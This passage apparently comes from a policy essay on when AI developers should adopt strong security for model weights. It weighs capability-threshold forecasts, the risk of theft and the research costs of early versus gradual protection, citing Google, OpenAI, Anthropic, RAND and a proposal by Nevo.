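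Sometimes a company can confirm a threshold only after a model has crossed it. Google's SL3 level applies once AI has substantially accelerated progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI therefore also has an earlier sign, an AI agent better than any human research scientist. Anthropic's threshold can apply before the pace of progress has doubled, if the company expects it to.

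The developer also has to guess how the thief will use the model. In the 40-hour example, a thief who can check the results and try three times needs only a 54% chance of success per try, if the tries are independent. That requires a horizon of about 44 hours instead of 263, so models reach it after five months instead of 14.5. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 55 hours, it was already good enough for this thief when Anthropic released it.

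Some errors in the calculation give defenders more time. Real operations are messier than tests, and a real target can fight back. If a real operation requires a horizon four times as long as the developer assumed, models will reach it about seven months later than predicted. A developer can't count on this extra time, but it also can't conclude from the calculation that an attack will work on the predicted date.

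### Securing early or in step with capability

A developer can build strong security in advance, or add protection as its models approach each threshold. One argument for adding it gradually is that strong isolation makes it harder for researchers to share code, use outside software and try new ideas. If that slowed research by 10% for five years, the developer would lose six months of progress, about twice as long as the best open-weight model has recently lagged behind the frontier.

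The benefit also depends on other companies. Google argues that its recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole industry follows them, since thieves could take a similar model from a less careful developer. Anthropic similarly argues that if only careful developers paused to add safety measures, those with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful ones could do less safety research.

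Google also doubts that every dangerous ability justifies the strongest protection. If a cyber-capable model is stolen, defenders can use AI to repair their systems, so Google thinks higher security for such models is probably unwarranted. It expects faster AI research to come from models combined with a company's own tools and working methods, which a thief would not get with the weights. A stolen copy also loses much of its advantage as free models improve. If these arguments are right, expensive security installed years early could slow research without preventing much harm.

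The argument for early security is that protections take a long time to install and a developer can't take back stolen weights. In 2024, RAND wrote that if AI improved rapidly, sufficient security would require much larger investments, "starting today". Waiting can also disrupt research, as it did when OpenAI had to move work to safer systems in the middle of developing Astra. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that security against the best-funded states becomes crucial once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold.

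The value of early security depends on how much harm a theft would do. Suppose early security slows research by 10% for two years, a loss of 2.4 months of progress, and a theft would erase a developer's six-month lead. In terms of the race between developers alone, early security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 40 percentage points. If the total harm, including attacks on other people, were ten times as large, a reduction of four points would be enough. People who agree about the warning time can therefore still disagree about whether to adopt security early.

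Whether a developer can wait for an alert before adding a protection depends on how long the protection takes to put in place. Limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights are mostly software and procedure. A developer that can put them in place within six months can wait for an alert, provided it uses the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. New facilities and chips take too long for that, so a developer that may need them has to start based on a forecast.

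Nevo's proposal makes early preparation less of a burden because it aims to have SL5 available as an option. A developer could build the facilities and test the hardware in advance, then accept the full burden on research only when its models became dangerous enough. The developer would still waste money if the danger came much later than expected.

Anthropic has begun some of this preparation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mainly to measure how much the security reduced productivity, and had studied which changes would take longest. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had put off much of the matching physical security to focus on other work.
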